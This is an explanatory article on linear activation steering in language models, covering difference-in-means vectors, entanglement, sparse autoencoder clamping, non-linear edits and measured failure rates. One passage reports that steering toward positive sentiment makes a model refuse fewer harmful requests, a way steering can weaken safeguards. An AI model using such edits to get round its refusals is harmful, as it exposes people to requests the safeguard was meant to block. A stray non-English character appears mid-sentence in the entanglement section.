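# Alternatives to linear activation steering: sparse autoencoder features, distributed interventions and non-linear activation editing

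## What is linear activation steering, and when are representations entangled?

Linear activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. To get more cheerful text, for example, an engineer computes a vector for cheerfulness and adds it at some point inside the network. This often works, but often the text barely changes, or something else changes along with the cheerfulness, such as how readily the model refuses a harmful request. One popular explanation is that concepts are "entangled" inside the model. Several proposed alternatives to linear steering start from this explanation. They include editing the units of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds the internal state from a few active parts), spreading the edit over many places in the network, and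 making the edit non-linear. Whether the explanation is right depends a lot on what "entangled" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a text continues. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which becomes token 1777. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends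 it to the text and starts again.

Each layer computes a vector from the one it receives and adds the two together. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, h has 1,600 entries. Since layers update the stream by addition, a person can add a vector to it too, and every later layer will process the result.

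### Computing and adding the vector

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues did this with as few as two prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processed the prompt "I hate you because". The unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love. A larger test used a vector for weddings and an unrelated opening. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with roughly 2% without steering.

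A single pair of prompts carries a lot that is peculiar to that pair. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore uses an average over many contrasting examples, and this difference-in-means vector has become the standard recipe:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

h′ = h + αv

Both means come from the same layer and usually from the same token position, such as the last token before an answer. The layer and position at which to add v must also be chosen, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes both, along with α, before any test results are seen.

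The number α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the activations don't change. At α = 1 every activation moves by the gap between the two averages, which takes the average activation without the concept to the average with it. Larger values overshoot, and negative values suppress the concept. Turner and colleagues typically needed absolute values between 3 and 15, which moved activations much further than the gap between their two prompts. The size of the edit depends on the length of αv, not on α alone, since doubling v and halving α gives the same edit. Careful experiments therefore also add random vectors of the same length as αv, to check that the effect comes from the direction and not merely from the size of the edit.

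*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, every method tested made the model follow instructions less well as the steering strength increased. At earlier layers, even the target concept grew stronger at first and then weakened. The shift αv is also a constant edit, meaning that it is the same whether the concept is absent from h, faint or already strong.

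### Concepts as directions

The recipe makes sense if a model encodes each concept as a direction in activation space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". In symbols,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one concept and each f is the amount of that concept in the text. Steering toward the first concept then just means increasing f₁.

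In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings of the claim. It can mean that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all differ along one shared direction, that a weighted sum of the entries of h measures the concept, or that adding a vector to h changes the concept. They proved that a suitable inner product (the rule for measuring angles between vectors) connects these meanings. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the last layer, immediately before the output. Steering usually acts on much earlier layers.

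How much of a model the linear representation hypothesis covers is also in dispute. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues cite token positions that a recurrent network stores in concentric shells and numbers that several language models lay out on a spiral as counterexamples. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support and is hard to refute. Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how the experimenter defines it. In a small model that predicts Othello moves, linear probes classified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, which suggests a non-linear code. The same kind of probe reached 99% when it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

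Steering needs only the weak version, provided the concept being steered is a direction at the layer where steering is applied. The other complication is that a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because a high-dimensional space can hold vastly more of these. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates superposition in a tiny network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a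 pentagon.

The drawback is interference between concepts. A later layer can measure how much of a concept the activation h contains with a readout, which is the dot product of h and the concept's direction. If two concepts' directions overlap, the readout of one includes some of the other. As long as few concepts are present at once, this interference stays small and a non-linear step can filter it out. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

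### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose three concepts have the unit directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). These are 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues found this triangular arrangement in their trained toy networks, and Shi and colleagues use it to show when filtering works.

A text with two units of b and nothing else has the activation 2b = (−1, 1.74). The readout of b is 2, and those of a and c are both −1. A common non-linear step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves b = 2, a = 0, c = 0. These values exactly match the text, so three concepts can share a plane.

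Now steer toward a. Adding αa changes the readout of a by α and the readout of b by −0.5α:

| α | Activation | Readout of a | Readout of b | Readout of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1.74) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | (0, 1.74) | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1.74) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (3, 1.74) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

At α = 4, concept b has fallen to zero, although the steering did not target it, and the target a reads 3 instead of 4. The first unit of steering is the least effective because it only cancels the −1 that b contributed to a. At α = 1, a still reads zero after the ReLU, while b has already lost a quarter of its value.

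Another possible steering vector is (0.87, 0.5), which is perpendicular to b and still points largely toward a. Adding 4.6 times this vector to 2b raises the readout of a to 3, as before, and leaves the readout of b at 2. However, it lowers the readout of c by 4, while adding plain a would lower it by 2. This is harmless on a text that contains no c, because the ReLU discards negative readouts. On a text full of c, it is worse than the original vector. No fixed vector can change the readout of a without also changing that of b or c, because only the zero vector in a plane is perpendicular to both b and c.

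The damage also depends on the readout. The point (3, 1.74) equals 4a + 2b, and no other non-negative combination of at most two concepts gives that point. A decoder that searched for such a combination would recover 4 and 2. The example therefore proves interference only for later layers that use a dot product and a ReLU, and whether a real model's later layers are that simple is an empirical question.

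### Four things that go by the name of entanglement

The triangle illustrates overlapping directions. Braun defines two concepts as entangled if their directions are not perpendicular. In word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse" because gender overlaps with profession. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case of three concepts in two dimensions to argue that control without side effects is impossible in principle when there are more concepts than dimensions. They conclude that unstable steering is not just a result of badly estimated vectors.

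That is correct if "without side effects" means exactly none. But Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that concept directions don't need to be perpendicular to each other. They distinguish the vector that writes a concept into the activation from the probe vector that measures it. The written directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap strongly without the concepts disturbing each other, as long as each concept's probe is perpendicular to the other's written direction. A steering vector v therefore needs to be perpendicular to the probes for other concepts, but it can overlap with their written directions. A better linear direction can満 meet this condition if the activation space has room for one; otherwise, changing v only changes which concepts are disturbed. How soon that room runs out depends on model size.

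Overlap between directions is not always a defect. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Words that often occurred together got overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct them. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". A steering vector for December that also brings up Christmas may therefore not be faulty. Braun makes a similar point about toxicity and negative sentiment, which no method could separate completely because toxic text is usually negative.

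Concepts that co-occur in the data used to build the vector cause a separate problem, even when all directions are perpendicular. Under the linear hypothesis, a difference-in-means vector is a sum of all concept directions, each weighted by how much more of that concept the positive examples contain on average than the negative ones. Suppose age and gender have perpendicular directions, and men make up 90% of the "old" examples but 50% of the "young" ones. The vector then contains one full step of age and 0.4 of a step toward male, so steering at α = 5 also moves gender by two steps. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates this failure in image generation, with an age vector built from a dataset of mostly old men.

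In language models, it is often harder to see when a steering vector has captured an unwanted attribute. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the models were correct almost exactly when they answered "contradiction", so a vector meant to capture better reasoning captured a preference for that label. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead did not help, which makes sense because the problem was in the examples.

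This is the kind of entanglement that a better linear direction can fix. One can balance the examples, swap the labels, or project the unwanted direction out of v, but it is hard to know what to balance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) identifies topic, writing style and length as common confounders and tries to remove them without having to specify them in advance. It measures the target against the average of many other concepts, then suppresses the variation that they all share. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to split steering vectors into candidate directions, then steers with each one to test its effect.

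Some evidence suggests that contaminated data matter more than crowding, at least for hitting the target. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built artificial activations in superposition, where they knew the true direction, and computed a difference-in-means vector from them. They then measured the distance between the two class averages relative to the scatter within each class, a statistic that predicts steering success in real models. It correlated strongly with how closely the vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) but not with the largest overlap between concepts (−0.01). However, they measured success by the effect on the target, so damage to other concepts, which the triangle illustrates, could still depend on overlap.

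A third case is concepts that need several dimensions or a curve. The usual example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A fixed vector can move Monday to Tuesday, but the same vector does not move Thursday to Friday. No single direction can fix this, but a set of vectors, one for each starting point, might, and so might an edit that depends on h. It can be hard, though, to tell a curved concept from several concepts that each have one direction. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, the twelve months also formed a circle, but each month had its own single direction, and the circle came from which months appear together in text.

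Finally, interference can arise later in the network, even when the edit itself changes only the intended concept. The many non-linear steps between the edited layer and the output can link concepts that were separate at the point of the edit. One such step is normalization, which rescales h to a standard length before a layer uses it. If h has length 3 and steering adds 4 units at right angles to it, the new length is 5, and after rescaling everything that was in h counts for three fifths of what it did before. Steering therefore weakens every other concept, even without any overlap. A later layer may also compute one concept from another. Zou and colleagues found that steering toward positive sentiment makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Braun lists this as a case of overlapping directions, but the same behavior would appear if the two directions were perpendicular and a later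 layer used sentiment to compute refusal.

Steering along a different direction can remove some of this unwanted effect. When α is small, the later layers respond roughly in proportion to the added vector, so one could subtract from v the part that moves the unwanted concept. But the response varies between inputs and stops being proportional as α grows, so a fixed vector can correct only the part of the effect that most inputs share.

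### Why steer, if one can prompt or fine-tune?

If the goal is only to control the output, prompting is hard to beat. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods using a score from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following. Prompting averaged 0.894, and difference-in-means steering averaged 0.239. The comparison covered only two Gemma 2 models and one set of 500 concepts, but the gap is large.

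Steering appeals for other reasons. It usually needs less data than fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training, and setting α to zero restores the original model. Turner and colleagues needed no labelled data or gradient computation. Steering strength can be adjusted numerically, at least over some range, whereas a prompt can be adjusted only by rewording it. Steering can also be combined with fine-tuning or prompting. Braun hopes that working on a model's own representations might generalize better than treating the model as a black box, but the unreliability Braun documents shows that this is still far off.

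The reason for steering that depends least on benchmark results is that it can test whether a model uses a concept. A probe that detects the concept in h shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. If changing h changes the output, that is evidence that the model does use it, and prompting can't provide this evidence for a particular direction at a particular layer. The less selective the edit is, the weaker the evidence. If v also carries an answer label or a topic, the output may change because of that instead of the concept.

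## Which of the alternatives are actually non-linear?

Most proposed alternatives to a fixed steering vector still change the activation in a constant or linear way. We can classify an edit by how its shift h′ − h, the activation after the edit minus the activation before it, depends on h. A constant edit has the same shift for every activation, h′ − h = c. In an affine edit, the shift is a matrix times the activation plus a fixed vector, h′ − h = Ah + b, and the edit is strictly linear if b is zero. An edit whose shift takes neither form is non-linear.

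### Four edits of two activations

Suppose a concept has the direction v = (1, 0), and take the activations (3, 4) and (0, 5), which both have length 5.

| Edit | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 5) becomes | The two shifts | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2v | (5, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | constant |
| Set the first coordinate to 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) and (2, 0) | affine |
| Rotate clockwise by 16.3° | (4, 3) | (1.4, 4.8) | (1, −1) and (1.4, −0.2) | linear |
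| Turn to the angle of (4, 3), keeping the length | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (1, −1) and (4, −2) | non-linear |

Setting the coordinate moves (3, 4) backward because that activation already contains more of the concept than the target. The shift along v is 2 − h·v, an affine function of h.

An affine edit always sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their results. The last edit sends both (3, 4) and (0, 5) to (4, 3), so if it were affine, it would also send their midpoint, (1.5, 4.5), to (4, 3). But the midpoint has length 4.74, and turning it to the target angle gives (3.79, 2.85), so the edit is non-linear. The test needs this third point because some affine map fits any two points. The other three edits do send the midpoint to the midpoint of their results.

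*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes both kinds of rotation. Each rotates only the part of h that lies in a fixed plane containing the concept direction. Rotation by a fixed angle is linear because it is multiplication by a matrix. Rotation to a target angle is non-linear because it depends on the length of that part of h. Vu and Nguyen mostly prefer the second kind, which puts every activation at an angle where the behavior is strong.

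That edit is non-linear, but it keeps less of the input than plain addition does. Adding 2v leaves the two activations as far apart as before, while turning both to (4, 3) erases the difference between them. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes Angular Steering for this, arguing that a single angle for all inputs suits a yes-or-no behavior such as refusal but is too crude for the range between flattery and honesty.

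A rotation by a fixed angle is also linear only if its plane and direction of turn are fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests an edit that turns each activation a fixed number of degrees toward v, in the plane containing both. A 16.3° turn takes (3, 4) to (4, 3) and its mirror image (3, −4) to (4, −3). The first turns clockwise and the second counterclockwise, so no single rotation matrix can do both.

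Another of their edits moves h along v by whatever distance gives the result a given angle with v. If the target is the angle of (4, 3), the edit moves (3, 4) to (5.33, 4) and (0, 5) to (6.67, 5). The distance depends on the length of the part of h perpendicular to v, so the edit is non-linear even though its direction never changes.

These distinctions disappear for a single activation, because adding the vector h′ − h has the same effect as any edit that turns h into h′. A non-linear method can therefore beat adding a constant vector only across activations that need different shifts. An experiment on one prompt with a vector tuned to that prompt can't show this advantage.

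### What clamping a sparse autoencoder feature does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each feature i from the activation, and the decoder adds up one direction per feature, weighted by these values:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + f₃(h)d₃ + …

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the feature's encoder and decoder directions, and cᵢ and b are constants. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalizing large feature values, so most features are zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

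Since ĥ is missing up to a third of the variance, passing it to the next layer in place of h would degrade the model's output even without steering. Templeton and colleagues therefore split the activation into the reconstruction ĥ and the error h − ĥ. They set one feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction, leave the error unchanged and add the two back together. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same method and gives its equations.

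Suppose feature k has the value fₖ(h) and its target value is t. Replacing fₖ(h) with t in the decoder's sum changes the reconstruction by (t − fₖ(h))dₖ. Adding the error back gives

h′ = ĥ + (t − fₖ(h))dₖ + (h − ĥ) = h + (t − fₖ(h))dₖ

The other features, the constant b and the reconstruction error all cancel. Clamping always moves the activation along the direction dₖ, and only the distance depends on the input. If the reconstruction error were not added back, the shift would also contain −(h − ĥ), which varies with the input in a complicated way and is unrelated to the chosen concept.

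The distance is not quite an affine function of h, because of the ReLU. Suppose a feature's encoder and decoder directions are both v = (1, 0), its constants are zero and the target is 2. Clamping then shifts (3, 4) by −1 and (0, 5) by +2 along v, just as setting the first coordinate to 2 would. On (−3, 4), however, the feature's value is 0 instead of −3, so clamping moves the activation by 2, to (−1, 4), while setting the coordinate would move it by 5. Clamping is therefore a constant edit where the feature is off and an affine edit where it is on. Jørgensen and Hansen use SAEs with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and the unchanged value above it, so in their SAEs the distance also jumps at the threshold.

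Features are inactive most of the time. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. As they point out, the feature was inactive in the contexts where they intervened, so the clamp added a fixed vector there.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried something similar with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature is active on only 0.007% of tokens, and its highest observed value is 4.77. When the feature is off, clamping it to 8.5 is the same as adding 8.5 times its direction. When it is at its maximum, the clamp adds only 3.73 times the direction. This difference matters once the model is writing about the tower, which it often does when steering works. Louapre got better results from clamping than from adding, but notes that an earlier benchmark found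 the opposite on other models.

The dependence on the input matters more when the target is zero, because the clamp removes whatever amount of the feature is present and does nothing to tokens where the feature is inactive. Subtracting a fixed vector would push the activations at those tokens in the negative feature direction. A clamp can also have a negative target, although the encoder never outputs a negative value. Templeton and colleagues note that a negative target just adds a negative multiple of the decoder direction.

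Many studies of SAE steering don't clamp features. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), for example, steers with an SAE by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, which is ordinary linear steering. It therefore compares SAEs and difference-in-means as two ways to find a vector, and the low score of the SAEs is not evidence about non-linear edits.

When Wu and colleagues test ReFT-r1, the benchmark's best steering method, they add a multiple of the learned vector, as they do for difference-in-means. The method is also easy to mistake for a non-linear one because, during training, it scales its vector by how strongly the concept is present in the text.

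An SAE is non-linear in how it finds and measures features. Its ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference between overlapping directions, as in the example of three concepts in a plane. This may give a better direction than a few labelled examples would, and a better measure of how much of the concept is already present. But in that example, moving along a still disturbs b and c, however a was found. Clamping can stop the movement earlier, but it can't change its direction to avoid b and c.

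### Distributed, curved and learned edits

Distributed steering concerns where the edit happens, which is separate from how the shift depends on h. Louapre also steered eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers, but adding a fixed vector at several layers is still a constant edit at each one. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) instead selects individual entries of the activation and multiplies each by its own factor, h′ᵢ = hᵢ + γᵢhᵢ. This shift depends on the input, but only linearly, so an entry that is zero stays zero at any strength.

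Manifold steering follows a curve through activation space, but its edit at each point on the curve is affine. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve through the average activations for, say, the days of the week, then replaces the model's activation h with a point p on the curve. For a given p, the shift is p − h, which is affine in h. The paper's linear baseline also replaces the activation, but with a point on the straight line between two averages. The two methods differ in the path p takes from start to end. Halfway between (5, 0) and (0, 5), the straight line gives (2.5, 2.5), while a circular arc centred on the origin gives (3.54, 3.54).

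One could also move each activation forward along the curve from its current position. This edit is generally non-linear, but if the days of the week formed a perfect circle, a rotation by one seventh of a turn would move each day to the next. A single matrix can therefore be enough to edit a curved concept even when no single fixed vector is.

Constant edits are a special case of affine edits. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that, of all the affine edits that give activations with one concept the same mean as activations with another, adding the difference between the means changes the activations least in average squared distance. This edit is difference-in-means steering at α = 1, and the result is a reason why constant edits are so common.

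The matrix is useful only for matching the spread of the activations as well as their mean. If the source activations along one coordinate have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target activations have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the edit is h′ = 3 + 0.5h. This moves an activation at 2 up by 2 and an activation at −2 up by 4.

Edits learned from examples can belong to any of the classes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives the formulas for two such methods. COAST, developed for models that control robots, is linear because it multiplies h by a matrix. K-Steer trains a non-linear classifier to recognize a behavior in h, then moves h in the direction that most improves the classifier's output, and this direction differs from one activation to the next.

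*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses no classifier. It scores an activation by its average similarity to examples of the target behavior minus its average similarity to examples of the source behavior, then moves the activation in the direction that raises this score fastest. If similarity decreases with distance, the activation moves toward target examples and away from source examples, and distant examples have little influence. If similarity is the dot product, the direction is the same for every activation and the method reduces to difference-in-means. In the paper's experiments, the step has a fixed length, so only its direction depends on the input.

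Such an edit can do things that no affine edit can. Suppose the source activations are scattered around 0 on a line and the target activations form two groups, at −3 and 3. Both means are 0, so the difference-in-means vector is zero and steering with it has no effect at any strength. An affine edit could stretch the line sixfold, which would send 0.5 to 3 and −0.5 to −3, but it would send 0.25 to 1.5, which is in neither group. An edit that depends on the nearest examples can move each activation toward the closer group. This example doesn't show whether real concepts have this structure.

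An edit that applies only under some condition is also non-linear, even if it adds the same vector every time. One version of Vu and Nguyen's method rotates only activations that already point toward the concept. Adding 2v under the same condition would move (3, 4) but not (0, 5).

| Method | Shift h′ − h | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference-in-means vector or an SAE decoder direction | αv | constant |
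| Adding vectors at several layers | a fixed vector at each layer | constant at each layer |
| Multiplying selected entries by fixed factors | γᵢhᵢ in entry i | linear |
| Matching the mean and spread of target activations | Ah + b | affine |
| Replacing the activation with a point p on a line or curve | p − h | affine |
| Clamping an SAE feature | (t − fₖ(h))dₖ | constant where the feature is off, affine where it is on |
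| Turning to a target angle | depends on a length | non-linear |
| Following a non-linear classifier or nearby examples | direction varies with h | non-linear |

More flexible edits need more data. In GPT-2-XL, a constant edit has 1,600 parameters to estimate and a full affine edit has about 2.6 million. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in a toy setting, where edits with more parameters could reach better results but needed more examples. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) raises the same concern about AlphaSteer, a learned edit whose parameter count grows with the square of the activation dimension.

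### Constant shifts have non-linear effects

The classification describes only what happens at the edited layer. Later layers are non-linear, and so is the effect of a constant shift on the text. Normalization is one source of this non-linearity. The Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models all rescale activations before each attention and feedforward step, so a constant shift reaches these steps as a rotation whose angle depends on the input. For example, adding 2v turns (3, 4) by 14.5° and (0, 5) by 21.8°. This is why Vu and Nguyen can treat adding a vector as a special case of rotation. The equivalence is incomplete because the residual stream also carries the activation forward without rescaling it, so its length still matters.

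Louapre's measurements show how unevenly the final effect can change with steering strength. With plain addition of the Eiffel Tower direction at layer 15, strengths below 5 changed almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, and the quality of its text dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it repeated the letter "E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The right strength also depended on the prompt. At 11, the model produced gibberish when asked who it was, but it worked the tower into an answer about business ideas.

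## How often does linear steering fail, and why?

In a common multiple-choice test of difference-in-means steering, the vector pushes roughly a third of prompts in the wrong direction. The share varies by behavior, from a few percent to half. Researchers have blamed badly built vectors, badly chosen steering strengths and the way models encode concepts. The evidence rules out some simple versions of these explanations, but it doesn't yet show how much each contributes.

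### Failure rates for individual prompts

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. Most of their 40 datasets consist of questions that a language model wrote to test for one trait, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars next week. Each question has two possible answers, A and B or Yes and No, and one of them shows the trait. The score for a question is the difference between two logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities:

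m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues computed a steering vector from 40% of each dataset. On held-out questions, they added it at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the scores. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative one means it pushes the model away from the trait.

The tests covered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative, which is about what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. In some datasets, however, the prompts fell into two clusters, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one of them.

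The answer labels explain part of this. A vector that only makes the model favor "A" would raise the score when A is the answer that shows the trait and lower it when B is, so half of the prompts would move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues had randomized the labels, which should have averaged out any preference for a letter, but steering still worked better toward one label than the other, and the favored label differed between datasets. This bias accounted for much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, while most of the variation remained unexplained in others.

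Whether steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Steering tended to work better on the same datasets in both models (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training data. This could mean that some datasets are poor, or that some traits are hard to steer in any model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They used 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it at α = 1. They built the vectors from seven types of prompt, which used different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples.

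Steering had a positive effect on average with every prompt type, and no type was clearly best. However, it lowered the score on 29–43% of test prompts, depending on the type, and on 3–50% of prompts in individual datasets. These figures include drops too small to change the model's answer, so they overstate how often steering produces a worse answer.

### Agreement between the training examples

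Each training question gives one activation difference, which is the activation with the trait answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0). If they give (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9), the average is (1, 0). All four differences have a length of about 5, but the second pair mostly cancels out, and its average is not close to either difference.

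Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, each difference in the first pair has a similarity of 0.6 to that pair's average, and each difference in the second pair has a similarity of 0.2 to its pair's average. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

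In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun also reports that the individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences in a dataset all have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst. A typical training example therefore points about 60° away from the steering vector even where steering works well.

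Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure of the separation between the two groups of activations also predicts steering success. Across six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, its correlation with success was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separation did not consistently predict success.

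Close agreement between the differences does not guarantee that a vector will steer well. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the differences became much more similar, but the resulting vectors steered no better. With some of these prompt types, ten training pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full data for most datasets. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same contrast between two instructions, which could make the differences similar even if they did not represent the trait consistently.

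### Other methods and many more models

All of these results come from a handful of models, whereas *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It covered three methods, none of which uses difference-in-means vectors. One of them, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers and adds no vector. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For example, if a prompt lists five English words with their French translations, a model can often translate a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model translate anyway. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces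 the corresponding activation in a prompt without them.

The test covered 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translations. Da Silva and colleagues counted the combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples:

| Method | At least half of the accuracy | At least 90% of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
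| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

Tuning here means trying different numbers of attention heads and different strengths. For example, the default settings use at most 16 heads in models of this size, but for naming capital cities with Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector had no effect until it included 128. All three rows also use the best layer for each combination. Even the 52% is optimistic, because *Steering off Course* reports the best result over all settings.

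Tuning therefore removed a large part of the failures, but not all. The differences between models remain unexplained. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and several other design choices, and found no clear pattern.

### Linear accessibility

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measure, linear accessibility, that predicts whether steering will work before anyone tries it. It applies to prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The experimenter records the activation h at some layer and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct token scores highest.

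To test the measure, Billa built a difference-in-means vector for one answer, added it to prompts with other answers and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across five very different groups of prompts, accessibility did not predict which group was easiest to steer. Billa suspected that differences in format hid the effect, and built new groups, each with two possible answers, about 22 prompts per answer and a consistent format. For 24 such groups, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

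Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 on three other models.

Accessibility correlates with steering success because both depend on the output matrix. Close to the output, adding a vector to h changes the token scores by roughly the output matrix times that vector. If this product favors "France", steering makes "France" more likely. High accessibility shows that the model already represents the answer in a form the output matrix can decode, so the difference between two answers probably has that form too. When the difference doesn't have that form, steering fails despite moderate accessibility. In one group about odd and even numbers, accessibility reached 0.27, but the steering vector ranked the token "odd" 13,440th,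 and steering had almost no effect.

Accessibility is zero in the early and middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, although a small neural network can already find the answer there. This network has two layers and adds a learned correction to h before the output matrix reads it. For simple arithmetic, the two measures compare as follows:

| Layer (of 26) | Linear accessibility | Accuracy with the small network |
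|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 23 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

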